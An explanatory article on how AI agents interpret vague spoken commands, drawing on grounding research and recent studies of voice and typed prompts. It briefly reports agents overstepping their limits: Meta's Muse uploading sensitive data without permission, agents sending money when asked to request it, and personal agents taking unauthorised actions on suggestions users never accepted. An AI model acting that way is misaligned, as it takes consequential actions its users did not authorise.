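# Inferring what users want from spoken, underspecified commands to AI agents

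## From a spoken request to an agent's action

An AI agent is an AI system that acts in the world by calling tools or operating software, for example to send an email, book a table or edit a file. People increasingly tell agents what to do by speaking, which is an imprecise way to give instructions. Speakers start before they have finished thinking, leave out what seems obvious and don't go back to check their wording. The agent has to infer their intent, meaning the outcome they want, including any constraints they didn't mention.

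Someone walking to a train might say to their phone, "Um, move my thing with Dina to Wednesday, no, Thursday, and let everyone know."

Nearly every part of the command is ambiguous, though a human assistant who knew the speaker's week could probably handle it. The name may have been Dina or Dana. "My thing" could be any of several calendar entries. The speaker gave a day, Thursday, but no time. "Everyone" might mean the people invited to the meeting or the whole team. It is also unclear whether the agent should send the messages immediately or wait until Dina has agreed to the new time.

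### Where people now speak to agents

Phone assistants are the most familiar case. In June, Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant. It draws on the user's messages, emails and photos, answers questions about what is on the screen, and takes actions across apps. Apple's list of releases dates its release to users to September 14. MacRumors reports that one request can now include several tasks, as the Dina command must, since it involves a calendar change and a round of messages.

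Programmers also talk to coding agents. *Using voice to code with AI* describes a September release in which OpenAI added experimental voice conversations to the terminal version of Codex, its coding agent. In *The next developer interface is ambient intelligence*, a post on GitHub's company blog, Woodward (2026) presents voice and agents as part of a shift from operating tools to "expressing intent". In *A new feature for my blog, built using my voice*, Willison (2026) describes having Codex build a newsletter index while he cooked dinner. Half an hour of talking, with an occasional question from the agent, produced most of the feature, but he needed another half hour of typing before he was happy to publish it. He still finds it quicker to paste in an error message than to describe one aloud.

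Customer service lines are harder to classify. *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), a news report of the US agency's own statement, says call routing and voice recognition handle 40% of calls, but much of that may be directing callers and reading out information rather than changing anything for them. Some airline trials clearly involve action. AFRAA, the African Airlines Association, summarises a report by the travel technology company Amadeus on trials in which an agent identifies the caller's booking, interprets a spoken request to change it, proposes options, states the fare difference and starts the payment.

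People can also speak to agents through wearables. Meta launched an agent called Muse on phones and the web in September 2026, then extended it to Apple Watch and Google's Wear OS watches on November 9. EconoTimes' *Meta Extends Muse AI Agent to Smartwatches With Voice and Text Access* (2026) reports that users can call Muse or dictate a request, and that it handles email and coordinates meetings. *Meta's Smart Glasses Are Getting Its 'Muse' AI Agent* (Heaney, 2026) reported in late September that Muse would come to smart glasses "soon", so that it could act while the phone stays in a pocket. However, a person who is not looking at a phone has less chance to notice that the device misheard.

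### Four sources of error

The simplest error is mishearing. The software may transcribe "Dina" as "Dana", and if the speaker also knows a Dana, the command still looks valid.

Linguistic ambiguity remains even when the agent hears every word correctly, because the words allow more than one meaning. "Tell Dina about the meeting on Thursday" could mean that the meeting is on Thursday or that the agent should tell Dina on Thursday. In "Book a table for two", "two" could be the size of the party or the time of the booking.

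A command is underspecified when, even with the available context, it does not determine which action the speaker wants. For example, "move my thing with Dina" is grammatically clear and easy to paraphrase, but if the speaker has three meetings with Dina this week, nothing in the sentence identifies which one to move.

In these three cases the speaker knows the answer, but sometimes the speaker has not yet decided. "Wednesday, no, Thursday" could be a slip of the tongue or a decision made mid-sentence. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) treats a meaning that is still vague, unstable or incomplete as a separate origin of misunderstanding. It argues that conversation moves so quickly that people ordinarily start talking before their message is complete. (It calls this "intent underspecification", a confusing label here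 because context can't supply a meaning the speaker hasn't settled on.) A clear example is in Willison's transcript, where he tells Codex to keep newsletters off his tag pages and date archive pages, then decides a few words later that the date pages should show them.

An agent can rarely detect indecision directly. The taxonomy's signs of it all appear after the request, when the speaker substantially revises it, gives contradictory explanations, or cannot say what it originally meant. Whether the speaker has decided still matters for what the agent does next. If the speaker knows which meeting to move, the agent can find out with a short question. If the speaker is still choosing between Wednesday and Thursday, it may help more to show which hours are free on each day, or to wait a moment.

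### When the same words are enough

She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, define a request as underspecified when its wording and the available context together fail to determine a unique intended sequence of actions. The same request can therefore be complete in one setting and underspecified in another. They distinguish this from ambiguity, which they treat as a property of language.

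Suppose the calendar shows a single meeting with Dina, on Tuesday at ten, with two other people invited, and all of them are free at ten on Thursday. Then "my thing" has one possible meaning, "everyone" most obviously means the people invited, and keeping the same hour is reasonable. The calendar also helps catch a mishearing of "Dina" as "Dana", because it has no meeting with a Dana. If the calendar instead shows a budget review, a lunch and a weekly call, all with Dina, and Thursday is full until four, an agent that acts on the same command is guessing which meeting to move and what time to move it to.

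People are very good at using context in this way. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a system spoke alerts to people working on a time-critical task. Some alerts did not name exactly what they referred to, and after these the listeners' first click was correct 92.7% of the time (793 of 855). These alerts lasted 1.7 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for the fully specified ones, so leaving words out saved time with little loss of accuracy. By the definition of She and colleagues, many of the shorter alerts were arguably not underspecified, since the situation settled what they meant. The roles were also the reverse of those in the Dina command, because the machine left things out and the people used their knowledge of the situation to fill them in. The experiment shows how much listeners can recover when they know the situation well, but it does not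 show that an agent with access to a calendar and a contact list knows the user's situation equally well.

Researchers define underspecification differently, which makes their results hard to compare. *LHAW* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks, reserves the term for requests that lack critical information and classes requests with several valid readings as "semantic ambiguity". It then runs agents on the incomplete tasks and calls a gap outcome-critical if they consistently fail without the missing information. *AM-Bench* (2026) counts both ambiguous and missing information as underspecification. It tests each kind in the goal, the context and the constraints, which gives six conditions to compare with a complete version of the same task. Under this scheme, "my thing" would be an ambiguity of context, because context includes the entities a task involves. The choice of definition affects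 what a score means, because an agent can sometimes guess what an ambiguous request means but cannot guess a detail it has no means of knowing.

### From sound to tool call

There are two broad ways to build the path from a voice to an action. In a cascade, a speech recogniser turns the sound into text and passes that text, the transcript, to a separate language model. Speech recognition is the name for this automatic conversion, and its standard measure is the word error rate:

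word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

The Dina command has fourteen words, so an error in one word gives a word error rate of 1/14, or about 7%. The rate is the same whether the recogniser substitutes "Dana" for "Dina", drops the "um", or drops the "no". Losing the "um" is harmless, but losing the "no" leaves "to Wednesday, Thursday", which no longer shows which day replaced the other.

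The language model receives the transcript along with whatever context the agent can reach, such as the calendar, the contact list and descriptions of the available tools. From these it composes a tool call, a structured instruction from the agent to a program, with named arguments. For the first half of the command it might look like this:

```
move_event(
  event = "Budget review with Dina",
  new_start = "2026-12-10 10:00"
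)
```

Slot values are the details an action needs, such as a name, a date or a file path. The speaker supplied "Dina" and "Thursday", but the calendar program also needs a particular event and a starting time, so the agent filled in "budget review" and "10:00". It may have found only one meeting with Dina and kept the original time, or it may have picked one of three. In both cases, the tool call looks the same and the program will carry it out.

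She and her colleagues designed a safeguard for this problem. It represents a tool call's arguments as parameter-value pairs, {(p₁, v₁), …, (pₙ, vₙ)}, and checks before the call runs whether each value derives from evidence in the user's request or in the results of earlier steps. "Thursday" would pass because the speaker said it, but "10:00" would need other evidence, such as a calendar entry the agent had already looked up. After a call runs, the language model receives the output and makes another call, asks the user something or reports that it has finished.

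The alternative to a cascade is a speech model, a language model that takes audio directly, without a separate transcript. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, compares the drawbacks of the two designs. A cascade leaves intermediate outputs, so an engineer can see from the transcript that "Dana" came from the recogniser. But the stages add delay, errors pass from one to the next, and plain text loses overlapping speech and prosody (the pitch, rhythm and stress of the voice). A firm "no" that cancels Wednesday and a doubtful "no..." that reopens the whole question can look the same in the transcript. A speech model can keep that difference, but its decisions are harder to inspect, especially when it also plans and calls the tools.

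The two designs overlap. Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time, also keeps an internal stream of text. Some older dialogue systems passed on several candidate wordings instead of one, so that both "Dana" and "Dina" remained possible. Which design gets more commands right is an empirical question.

Timing complicates both. Some systems begin to interpret a sentence, and even prepare an action, while the person is still talking. Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which an interpretation the system could still revise becomes stored information, a plan or a request ready to run. Detecting that the speaker has stopped is different from having enough evidence to commit. An agent that commits on hearing "Wednesday" may move the meeting before the speaker adds "no, Thursday".

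### Why a wrong guess costs more when the system acts

If a chatbot misreads a question, the user can read the unhelpful answer and ask again, though people do sometimes act on wrong answers. An agent can act on its misreading before the user has a chance to catch it. She and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to "request $30 from Daniel" and finds that it has sent Daniel the money. In another of their examples, the user tells the agent to "handle" a request and it pays overdue tickets, although the user might have wanted to reject the request or just to hear about it. Sending Daniel money plainly contradicts the instruction, but paying the tickets fits the word "handle", so a check that only compared the action with the wording could let it through.

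In the Dina command, a mistaken message is harder to undo than a mistaken calendar change. The agent can move a meeting back from the wrong hour, but some of the nine people who receive the message will have rearranged their day before a correction arrives. A successful tool call doesn't reveal the mistake either. As Xu and colleagues point out, carrying out an action is not evidence that it brought about the state the user wanted. If the agent moves the wrong meeting, the calendar program will still report success, and the agent can then truthfully tell the speaker that the meeting has moved.

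Meta employees who tested Muse before its release reported a failure of this general kind, in which the agent uploaded sensitive information without permission, according to internal posts that Reuters saw and NDTV described. These individual complaints don't show how often this happens. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promises that the agent checks with the person before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. For the Dina command, this check would hold back an email the speaker did not yet want to send. It is weaker protection against the wrong name, because someone who glances at a watch and taps "yes" can easily miss a one-vowel difference.

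## How people establish that they have understood each other

A human assistant who hears "move my thing with Dina" can frown, ask "the budget review?" or open the calendar entry where the speaker can see it. Any of these responses shows the speaker whether the assistant understood. Establishing that you have understood each other well enough for the purpose at hand is called grounding. Much of the research on grounding builds on 1980s work by the psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues.

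### Presentation and acceptance

People in conversation rely on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share and know that they share. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argued that most theories made common ground too easy to establish by assuming that whatever a speaker says becomes part of it unless the listener objects. If Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", Bob may hear "She's sleeping" or think Ann means someone else, and then he has no reason to object.

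Clark and Schaefer divide a contribution to conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker produces an utterance for the listener to consider. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it, and the speaker registers that evidence. In one of their recorded examples, a man asks how much time off Norman gets and his partner says "pardon". He repeats the question, and the partner answers "oh, only Friday and Monday". The man had spoken a complete question the first time, but he hadn't yet succeeded in asking it. The content of the answer was also evidence of understanding, because a reply about pounds a month would have shown him that his partner had misunderstood.

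In Clark and Schaefer's model, "acceptance" covers only understanding. A listener who replies "No, I won't" to a request has accepted it in this sense while refusing to carry it out.

Understanding is never perfect, so people need a point at which to stop checking it. Under Clark and Schaefer's grounding criterion, they can stop when speaker and listener both believe the listener has understood what the speaker meant to a degree "sufficient for current purposes". Clark and Brennan's *Grounding in Communication* (1991) shows how the amount of checking depends on the purpose. British callers to directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator over 70% of the time, because one wrong digit would have made the number useless. People don't check gossip this way. Parts of the Dina command need different amounts of checking, since "Thursday" has to be exactly right but "let everyone know"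 leaves the wording of the message open.

Clark and Schaefer rank the evidence a listener can give, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. continued attention, such as keeping eye contact
2. starting a relevant next turn, such as answering the question
3. an acknowledgement, such as a nod or "uh huh"
4. a demonstration of what the listener took the speaker to mean, such as a paraphrase
5. a display, which repeats some or all of the words exactly

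Clark and Schaefer propose that each acceptance in a conversation needs weaker evidence of understanding than the one before it. Otherwise, every "uh huh" would need an "uh huh" in return, and no conversation would end. For example, one speaker gives a book's number as "F six two", the other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the second says "thanks very much" and moves on.

### Why a vague request can be reasonable

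Clark and Brennan argue for a principle of least collaborative effort, under which people try to minimise the work that speaker and listener do together, from the start of a contribution until both have accepted it. They propose this in place of an older view that put the burden on the speaker to produce an utterance the listener could understand readily and completely.

Competent speakers say untidy things because they are short of time, make errors, and often don't know which description the listener will recognise. Clark and Brennan give the example of someone describing an abstract figure as "the person ice skating that has two arms?" With the rising intonation, the speaker asks whether the description is good enough, which they could not have settled by planning alone, and invites the partner to offer a better one.

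"My thing with Dina" works in the same way. To name the meeting precisely, the speaker would have to recall its title, or stop walking and open the calendar. That effort would be wasted if the assistant knows of only one meeting with Dina. If it knows of three, it can ask "the budget review?" and the speaker can say "yes", so a vague request takes little effort as long as the assistant asks when it is unsure.

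The speaker also needs the listener's help to notice what the command left out. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that omissions are not random, because people often leave out what seems obvious to them even when an assistant could reasonably read the request in several ways. Rereading the command may not help a speaker who still finds the missing detail obvious.

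Past conversations make short requests less likely to be misunderstood. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from the 1960s in which pairs described unfamiliar patterns over the telephone. Once a pair had settled on a way to refer to a pattern, they needed fewer words and fewer clarifications. Similarly, if an assistant moved the same meeting last month, "my thing with Dina" may already be an agreed name for it.

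### What changes when the listener goes away to work

The easiest way for people to establish that they have understood each other depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight "constraints", which are easier to understand as features that a medium may or may not offer. The phone call column below is their own classification. The other two columns apply their definitions to a typed prompt and to a spoken command that an agent then works on alone for an hour.

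| Feature | Phone call | Typed prompt | Spoken command, then an hour alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence: both are in the same surroundings | No | No | No |
| Visibility: they can see each other | No | No | No |
| Audibility: they communicate by speaking | Yes | No | Yes, though a transcript drops the intonation |
| Cotemporality: the message arrives as the speaker produces it | Yes | No | Only during the command |
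| Simultaneity: both can send and receive at once | Yes | No | No |
| Sequentiality: no other business comes between a turn and its reply | Yes | Usually | No |
| Reviewability: the message stays available afterwards | No | Yes | For the agent, and for the speaker if the app shows it |
| Revisability: the speaker can revise in private before sending | No | Yes | No |

Among the seven media in Clark and Brennan's table, the closest match to giving an agent a spoken command is leaving a message on an answering machine, which offers only audibility and reviewability. But someone who leaves an unclear message can usually expect a call back before anything happens, while an agent may start work at once.

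A person on the phone can't revise in private and is under pressure not to pause, since the other person may take a long silence as the end of the turn. Phone calls therefore contain plenty of half-formed sentences, which the partner can query within a second or two. The partner also makes up for being invisible by acknowledging answers aloud more often. In an analysis that Clark and Schaefer cite, people followed an answer with an "m" or similar 50% of the time on the telephone and 36% of the time face to face. Someone typing a prompt gets no such signals but can reread and fix it before sending.

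People often speak commands in half-formed sentences, as they would on the phone, but the agent's feedback can be slow, like a reply to a letter. Clark and Brennan predict that when the other person can't respond at once, speakers will try hard not to rely on them to repair misunderstandings. People probably don't do this with agents, because talking to one feels like conversation, but how spoken and typed prompts differ still has to be measured. Misunderstandings also build on one another. For example, an agent that picks the wrong meeting in the first minute may spend the rest of the hour rearranging other people's calendars around it.

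People can speak to an agent and still check that it has understood them. Willison talked to Codex for half an hour, and the agent occasionally asked him questions, which made the exchange much closer to a phone call. An agent that asks about the meeting before it starts work provides much of the same chance to check understanding.

### What feedback is worth

*Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (Clark and Krych, 2004) used Lego to measure the value of feedback. A "director" who could see a finished model told a "builder" how to assemble a copy. Twenty-eight pairs could talk freely, and for half of them a barrier hid the builder's blocks and hands from the director. In another 10 pairs, the director recorded the instructions and the builder worked from the tape in a later session. Each pair built ten models of six to eight blocks.

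When the director could see the builder's workspace, the pairs took 90 seconds per model, compared with 194 seconds when the barrier hid it, and used fewer than half as many words. Seeing each other's faces made no measurable difference. Builders whose workspace was visible often held a block just above where they thought it should go, and directors changed their sentences midway in response. A voice agent with a screen could do something similar by highlighting the budget review while the speaker is still talking.

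Accuracy depended on being able to interact at all. Pairs who could talk rarely went wrong, whether or not the director could see the blocks. Builders working from tape got many more models wrong:

| Condition | Models with an error | Blocks with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Talking, workspace hidden | 5% | 0.8% |
| Recorded instructions | 39% | 12.5% |

The directors who made recordings could plan for as long as they liked before speaking. The builders paused or rewound the recordings almost eight times per model, and still took about a minute longer than builders who could talk to their director. Clark and Krych gave the worst set of recordings, from which the first builder had got all ten models wrong, to a second builder, who got nine wrong. This is only one set of recordings, but it suggests that the instructions were at fault and that an agent with perfect hearing would have failed too.

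The danger is probably smaller for the Dina command than the experiment suggests. The directors had to describe odd shapes to strangers, and the builders had only the tape to go on, whereas an agent can also check a calendar.

### Traum's criticisms

David Traum, a computer scientist who worked on dialogue systems, wanted a model that a machine could use during a conversation. In *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, he calls Clark and Schaefer's account influential but hard to use for this purpose.

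His main complaint is that the two phases can be identified only in hindsight. Suppose someone says "Move the boxcar to Corning", then "and load it with oranges", and the listener says "ok" once at the end. Clark and Schaefer's rules count the two instructions as one presentation, but as two if the listener also says "ok" after the first. When the speaker finishes saying "Corning", the two conversations are still identical, so a system can't tell whether the presentation is complete.

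Traum also doubts the ranking of evidence, which puts verbatim repetition at the top. A paraphrase usually shows more understanding, because repeating words proves only that the listener heard them. An agent could repeat "my thing with Dina" perfectly without knowing which meeting the user meant.

He is equally wary of treating the next turn as evidence, since a listener who has missed something may also carry on. He asks whether the reply would have made sense without the earlier utterance. By that test, "Done" is poor evidence that an agent understood the Dina command, because it would make sense after almost any command, and "The budget review is now on Thursday at ten" is much better evidence.

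Traum replaces the phases with seven grounding acts: initiate, continue, acknowledge, repair, request repair, request acknowledgement and cancel. Each act moves a unit of content from one state to another. "Move my thing with Dina to Thursday" initiates a unit, which then needs acknowledgement. If the agent asks "Which meeting?", it requests a repair, which the user must then provide. The user's answer, "The budget review", supplies the repair, and an "OK" from the agent grounds the unit. At each step, the system can use the unit's state to determine what has to happen next and who has to do it. The grounded state is only a best guess, and a later repair can reopen the unit.

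Traum acknowledges that his model treats content as either grounded or not, with nothing in between, and that it handles ambiguous acts poorly. For example, an agent that repeats "Thursday" could be confirming the day, correcting it or asking about it. He also acknowledges that the model suits speech better than other media. In one set of spoken planning dialogues, over 93% of substantive turns received some grounding response, compared with 41% of communications in a mystery game that people played by typing in a virtual world with a shared whiteboard.

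To account for such differences, he suggests weighing the value of each possible grounding act against the time and attention it takes. An act is more valuable when the content matters more and when the act would add more to what the two already have in common. This gives an agent a reason to check who "everyone" is before sending a message, unless the answer is already clear.

### What language models do

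In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether language models establish common ground in conversation. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. At each of the expert's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the expert's message. The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human experts' to contain a clarification, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. In the support and charity conversations, the model never asked for clarification.

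Training on human or simulated preferences between answers seems to have been part of the cause. As the researchers trained a small open model this way, its grounding acts matched the human ones less and less. In the preference data, 18% of the rejected answers contained a question, compared with 14% of the preferred ones. When GPT-3.5 was told to ask more, follow-up questions in the support conversations rose from 11% of messages to 42%, above the human 28%, but they still mostly came in the wrong places.

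Those models are long out of date. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same lead author, used logs of real use instead of simulations. It compared WildChat and Bing Chat, two sets of conversations with OpenAI models, to MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. A smaller model labelled every turn. Users asked for clarification in 6% of turns, against 2% for the models, and asked almost sixteen times as many follow-up questions as the models did.

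The threefold gap compares users with models, so it does not show how models differ from human assistants, who also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns in MultiWOZ. Models and human assistants differed more clearly in how often users had to correct them or rephrase their own requests, which happened in about 23% of turns with a model and about 7% with a person. The models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. The tasks were different, so some of these differences may come from what people wanted. Misunderstandings also tended to persist. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn would try to fix a misunderstanding rose from 12% to 30% if the user's previous turn had done so.

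The researchers used WildChat to build RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening messages in which a model should ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or do neither. Models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23% accuracy, below the 33% expected from random choice. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was. A small Llama model reached 54% when a second model predicted which messages would cause trouble and added an instruction to ask. That result is partly circular, because the researchers had used the same kind of predictor to choose and label the test messages.

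RIFTS also penalises some behaviour that would be sensible today. For example, it counts a request to predict a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion as needing clarification. A model with no access to current information can't do much with that request, but an agent with web search can look up the fixture.

Newer models still tend to act without asking for clarification. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" and let agents ask what the task was. GPT-5.6-Sol took an ordinary action instead of asking in 81% of responses in a simulated household, 37% in a simulated science lab and 95% in a simulated shop. In some of these tests, earlier moves gave clues about what to do next, so acting without asking was not always unreasonable.

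### Agreements that have to last

Personal agents now keep memories between conversations, as human colleagues do. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested whether those memories preserve the difference between an agreement and a suggestion. In their main example, an assistant offers to decline future cold sales pitches without asking. The user accepts in one version of the history and changes the subject in another. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it without asking only if the user accepted the offer.

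The researchers wrote 160 scenarios of this kind, each with five versions of the history, for 800 tests in total. The agents ran on small, fast models such as GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.8-Flash, with several memory systems. An agent got a pair right only if it acted where the user had accepted and asked where the user had not. The best combination of model and memory system got 23% of pairs right, slightly below the 25% expected from flipping a coin between acting and asking.

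Giving the agents more information did not reliably help. With the whole conversation history, the Qwen model got 14% of pairs right. Worse, when two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, kept ignored suggestions in memory, they stored 86% to 100% of them as confirmed information or as facts about the user. The next time the agent consulted its memory, its own suggestion looked like an instruction from the user.

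Recording the status of each proposal helped much more. A DeepSeek model got 41% of pairs right when it was given a record of which suggestions the user had accepted, up from 7% when it was given only the suggestions. In a separate test with step-by-step reasoning turned on, it reached 73%. The researchers also built an add-on that records who proposed an arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies, and checks this record before any consequential action. With one memory system, the add-on cut the Qwen model's unauthorised actions from 44% to 8%.

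Real conversations are less clear-cut than these scenarios. Chen and colleagues found that users in WildChat ignored 24% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41% only implicitly, and the agents they tested treated ignored and implicitly accepted proposals much alike. Clark and Schaefer distinguish understanding from agreement. If an agent offers to keep all meetings with Dina to the mornings and the speaker replies "and book me a taxi", the speaker may well have understood the offer but has not agreed to it.

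### Does an agent that can look things up need less grounding?

A human assistant may have to ask which meeting the speaker means, while an agent can search the calendar in a second. On this view, the Lego experiment and the studies of chatbots overstate the problem, because the builders and most of the chatbots had nowhere to look up the missing information. *LHAW* similarly classes a gap as benign if the agent can fill it by exploring its surroundings, for instance by listing a folder's contents. Traum's way of weighing whether to ask supports the same conclusion. If the calendar shows only one meeting with Dina, asking about it adds very little and still interrupts someone who is running for a train.

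The objection is right about recorded facts, but a calendar doesn't show whether the speaker wants Dina's agreement before the others hear about the change. People tend to leave out such details because they seem obvious to them. Agents can also fail to use evidence they have. When Chen and colleagues gave agents the full history, 71% of the errors occurred with the relevant evidence available.

Silently looking things up also fails the grounding criterion, which requires both people to believe that the listener has understood, because only the agent learns the result. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, a 2026 study of research agents, distinguishes agents that ask about an unclear query, agents that state an assumption and carry on, and agents that show no sign of noticing. Stating the assumption is a sensible compromise for a research report, since the user can read it and ask for another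 version. In the Dina command, saying "I assumed you meant the budget review" helps only if the speaker hears it before the agent sends the emails.

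## How spoken instructions differ from typed ones

It isn't obvious whether people specify more or less when they speak than when they type. If the speaker had typed the Dina command, it might have read "Move budget review with Dina to Thurs 10am, email invitees," which is shorter and much more exact than the spoken version. But someone speaking might also have mentioned that Wednesday is no good because Dina is travelling, which would help the agent if Thursday turned out to be full.

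### The case that people say more aloud

People type original writing at 19 to 40 words per minute and speak at 125 to 175, according to *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a position paper. *Being a Long Prompter*, a May 2026 blog post from the University of Washington research group PLSE, argues that slow typing changes what people write. It divides a prompt into core requirements, background information and implementation details. An agent can usually do without the implementation details, but people who trim them to save typing tend to leave out some of the core requirements and background too. The background matters most when the agent reaches a decision the prompt didn't cover, because knowing the reason for a task helps it choose more sensibly.

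The post includes an unedited dictated prompt, several hundred words long, which asks a coding agent to make a subtitle extractor handle text that appears one letter at a time. The developer explains why the current software fails, works through the changes to the first and last steps, admits to having forgotten the steps in between, and asks the agent to analyse those in the same way. Many people would have left out most of this if they were typing. The prompt also identifies a file by its subject instead of its path, and mentions "sobo detection", probably a mistranscription of Sobel, a standard method for finding edges in images. The developer can be this imprecise because the agent first writes an engineering guide, usually over 500 lines, which the developer corrects before any coding starts.

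A participant in *A Design Study on Voice-based Interaction for Immersive Network Visualization and Analysis* (2026) also felt pressure to shorten requests when typing, saying that texting "forces me to say less of what I want". Participants felt less need to refine their phrasing for a machine than for a person, which makes speaking easier but makes their instructions rougher.

People use more words when they speak than when they type. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026), an AI system interviewed people in Germany about migration policy, either aloud or by text chat. Speakers used 609 words on average and typists 300. Typed sentences were longer and denser, and typed answers shrank more as the interview went on. The researchers warn against attributing the whole gap to speaking, because the voice and text interviewers ran on different models and took turns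 differently, and more people dropped out when they had to speak. People also have more reason to talk at length when giving opinions in an interview than when telling an agent what to do.

### What the extra words contain

The best evidence on instructions comes from people describing charts. In *Chart What I Say*, Ponochevnyi and Kuzminykh (2024) gave 25 people short texts containing statistics. The participants imagined a chart for each text and described it aloud, as if telling a virtual assistant how to make it. The researchers compared 76 of these descriptions with 200 typed ones from an existing collection. The spoken descriptions averaged 175 words and the typed ones 10. Attributes such as colour and size appeared in 24% of the spoken descriptions and 7% of the typed ones.

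This looks like strong support for speech, but the typists had been describing a chart that was already in front of them. In a follow-up, Ponochevnyi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Talk Me Through It*, had 23 other people type instructions for imagined charts, using the same texts. The typed instructions became much longer, and the result for attributes reversed:

| | Spoken | Typed |
|---|---|---|
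| Average length | 175 words | 80 words |
| Names chart elements, such as the title or an axis | 82% | 98% |
| Gives their characteristics, such as colour or size | 24% | 46% |
| Says how to arrange them, such as position or order | 28% | 45% |
| Contains corrections, repetitions or comments on the description itself | 61% | 20% |

Ponochevnyi and colleagues call the spoken instructions "richer" because they contain more varied forms of command and more complex language. But the typed instructions were better specified, which is what matters to an agent. Repeating a request adds words without specifying details such as the colour of a bar.

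The comparison is weakened because different people spoke and typed, and the researchers asked the speakers clarifying questions, which may have led them to give longer descriptions. The difference in length was much smaller in a later part of the study, where 19 people both spoke and typed instructions and saw the resulting chart each time. Their first instructions averaged 78 words when spoken and 58 when typed.

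Some spoken instructions included reasons, as the blog post would predict. One participant asked for value labels "so I can see the exact percentage". But neither chart study counted reasons, so the evidence that speech preserves them still comes mostly from the experience of people who like dictating. On current evidence, speakers use more words and may explain more, but they give fewer exact details.

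### Sending a prompt without rereading it

Typists can see what they have written and fix it before sending, a difference between media that Clark and Brennan described long before voice agents existed. *Say What?* (Riegel, Pădurean and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much this matters, from 919 students on an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland. Each problem showed examples of a function's inputs and outputs, and students had to type or speak a prompt that would make a language model produce the right code. If they spoke, the transcript appeared in the message box, where they could edit it before sending.

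The table shows how often a student's first prompt produced working code, with the number of students in brackets:

| Problem | Typed | Voice, unedited | Voice, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the negative values in a list | 52% (830) | 35% (51) | 38% (26) |
| Add up the even values | 58% (831) | 38% (40) | 50% (30) |
| Find the position of the last zero | 36% (830) | 31% (35) | 26% (35) |

In the first two problems, the odds of success with unedited voice prompts were about half those with typed prompts, a statistically significant difference. The unedited voice prompts were longer on average in all three problems, but the extra words did not make up for this disadvantage.

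Students who edited their transcripts did not differ significantly from typists, which fits the idea that reviewing a transcript helps. The result does not establish this, because the groups were tiny. The edited prompts also did barely better than the unedited ones on the first problem, and worst of all on the third.

Students also chose how to enter their prompts, and 813 only typed, so the few who spoke may have differed in other ways. The speech recogniser was not configured to expect programming terms, so some failures may be transcription errors. Nearly everyone solved every problem they attempted, and on the first problem, those who typed and those who submitted unedited speech needed about the same number of messages (1.7). Students could easily correct mistakes because automatic tests showed when the code was wrong, but no such test exists for an email sent to the wrong people.

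The students' comments suggest that typing offers more than a chance to review. One student felt limited by "thought speed" rather than typing speed. Typing let this student think while writing and revise earlier parts of a sentence, whereas speaking meant planning everything first or cleaning up afterwards. But another student thought harder about what the code needed to do when saying it aloud. Others suggested speaking a rough version and then switching to the keyboard.

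Exact symbols are especially hard to say aloud. Riegel and colleagues describe an earlier study in which school students, talking to an AI system about their programs, often put code into words poorly and sometimes got nonsensical output. Someone typing a file path has to spell it out, but a speaker will more naturally say "the settings file in the main folder", which identifies the file only if there is just one like it.

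In a small pilot study, *Voice Modality, Engagement, and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Co-Creation*, Shi and Xue (2026) found that voice significantly reduced the quality of what people produced with AI on tasks with set rules. Spoken prompts were more fragmented, and people engaged less deliberately. Speaking also tended to widen the gap between how much people trusted the result and how much they should have, and expertise tended to reduce these effects, but neither result was conclusive. Shi and Xue suggest that talking fluently makes people feel they have thought carefully when they haven't. If so, people who speak may be less inclined to check the transcript even when it is in front of them.

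### HIVE and the cost of spoken phrasing

In studies of real speakers, what people say, how they phrase it and how the recogniser transcribes it all change at once. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, August 2026) isolated the phrasing with a tool called HIVE, the Human Input-Variation Engine. The tool altered written test questions to look like speech, dictation or careless typing, so the study used no microphones. The study then compared a model's answers to the original and altered versions of each question.

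A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, simulated speech by rewriting each question either conversationally, with fillers and false starts, or in the style of a prepared talk. It was told to keep every fact. The conversational version of one arithmetic problem began "um, so, like, if Miguel, uh, uses two pads of paper". Further steps imitated dictation software by deleting the fillers, tidying the wording or shortening the whole question. To simulate typing, simple programs added six kinds of error, such as hitting a neighbouring key or missing a space.

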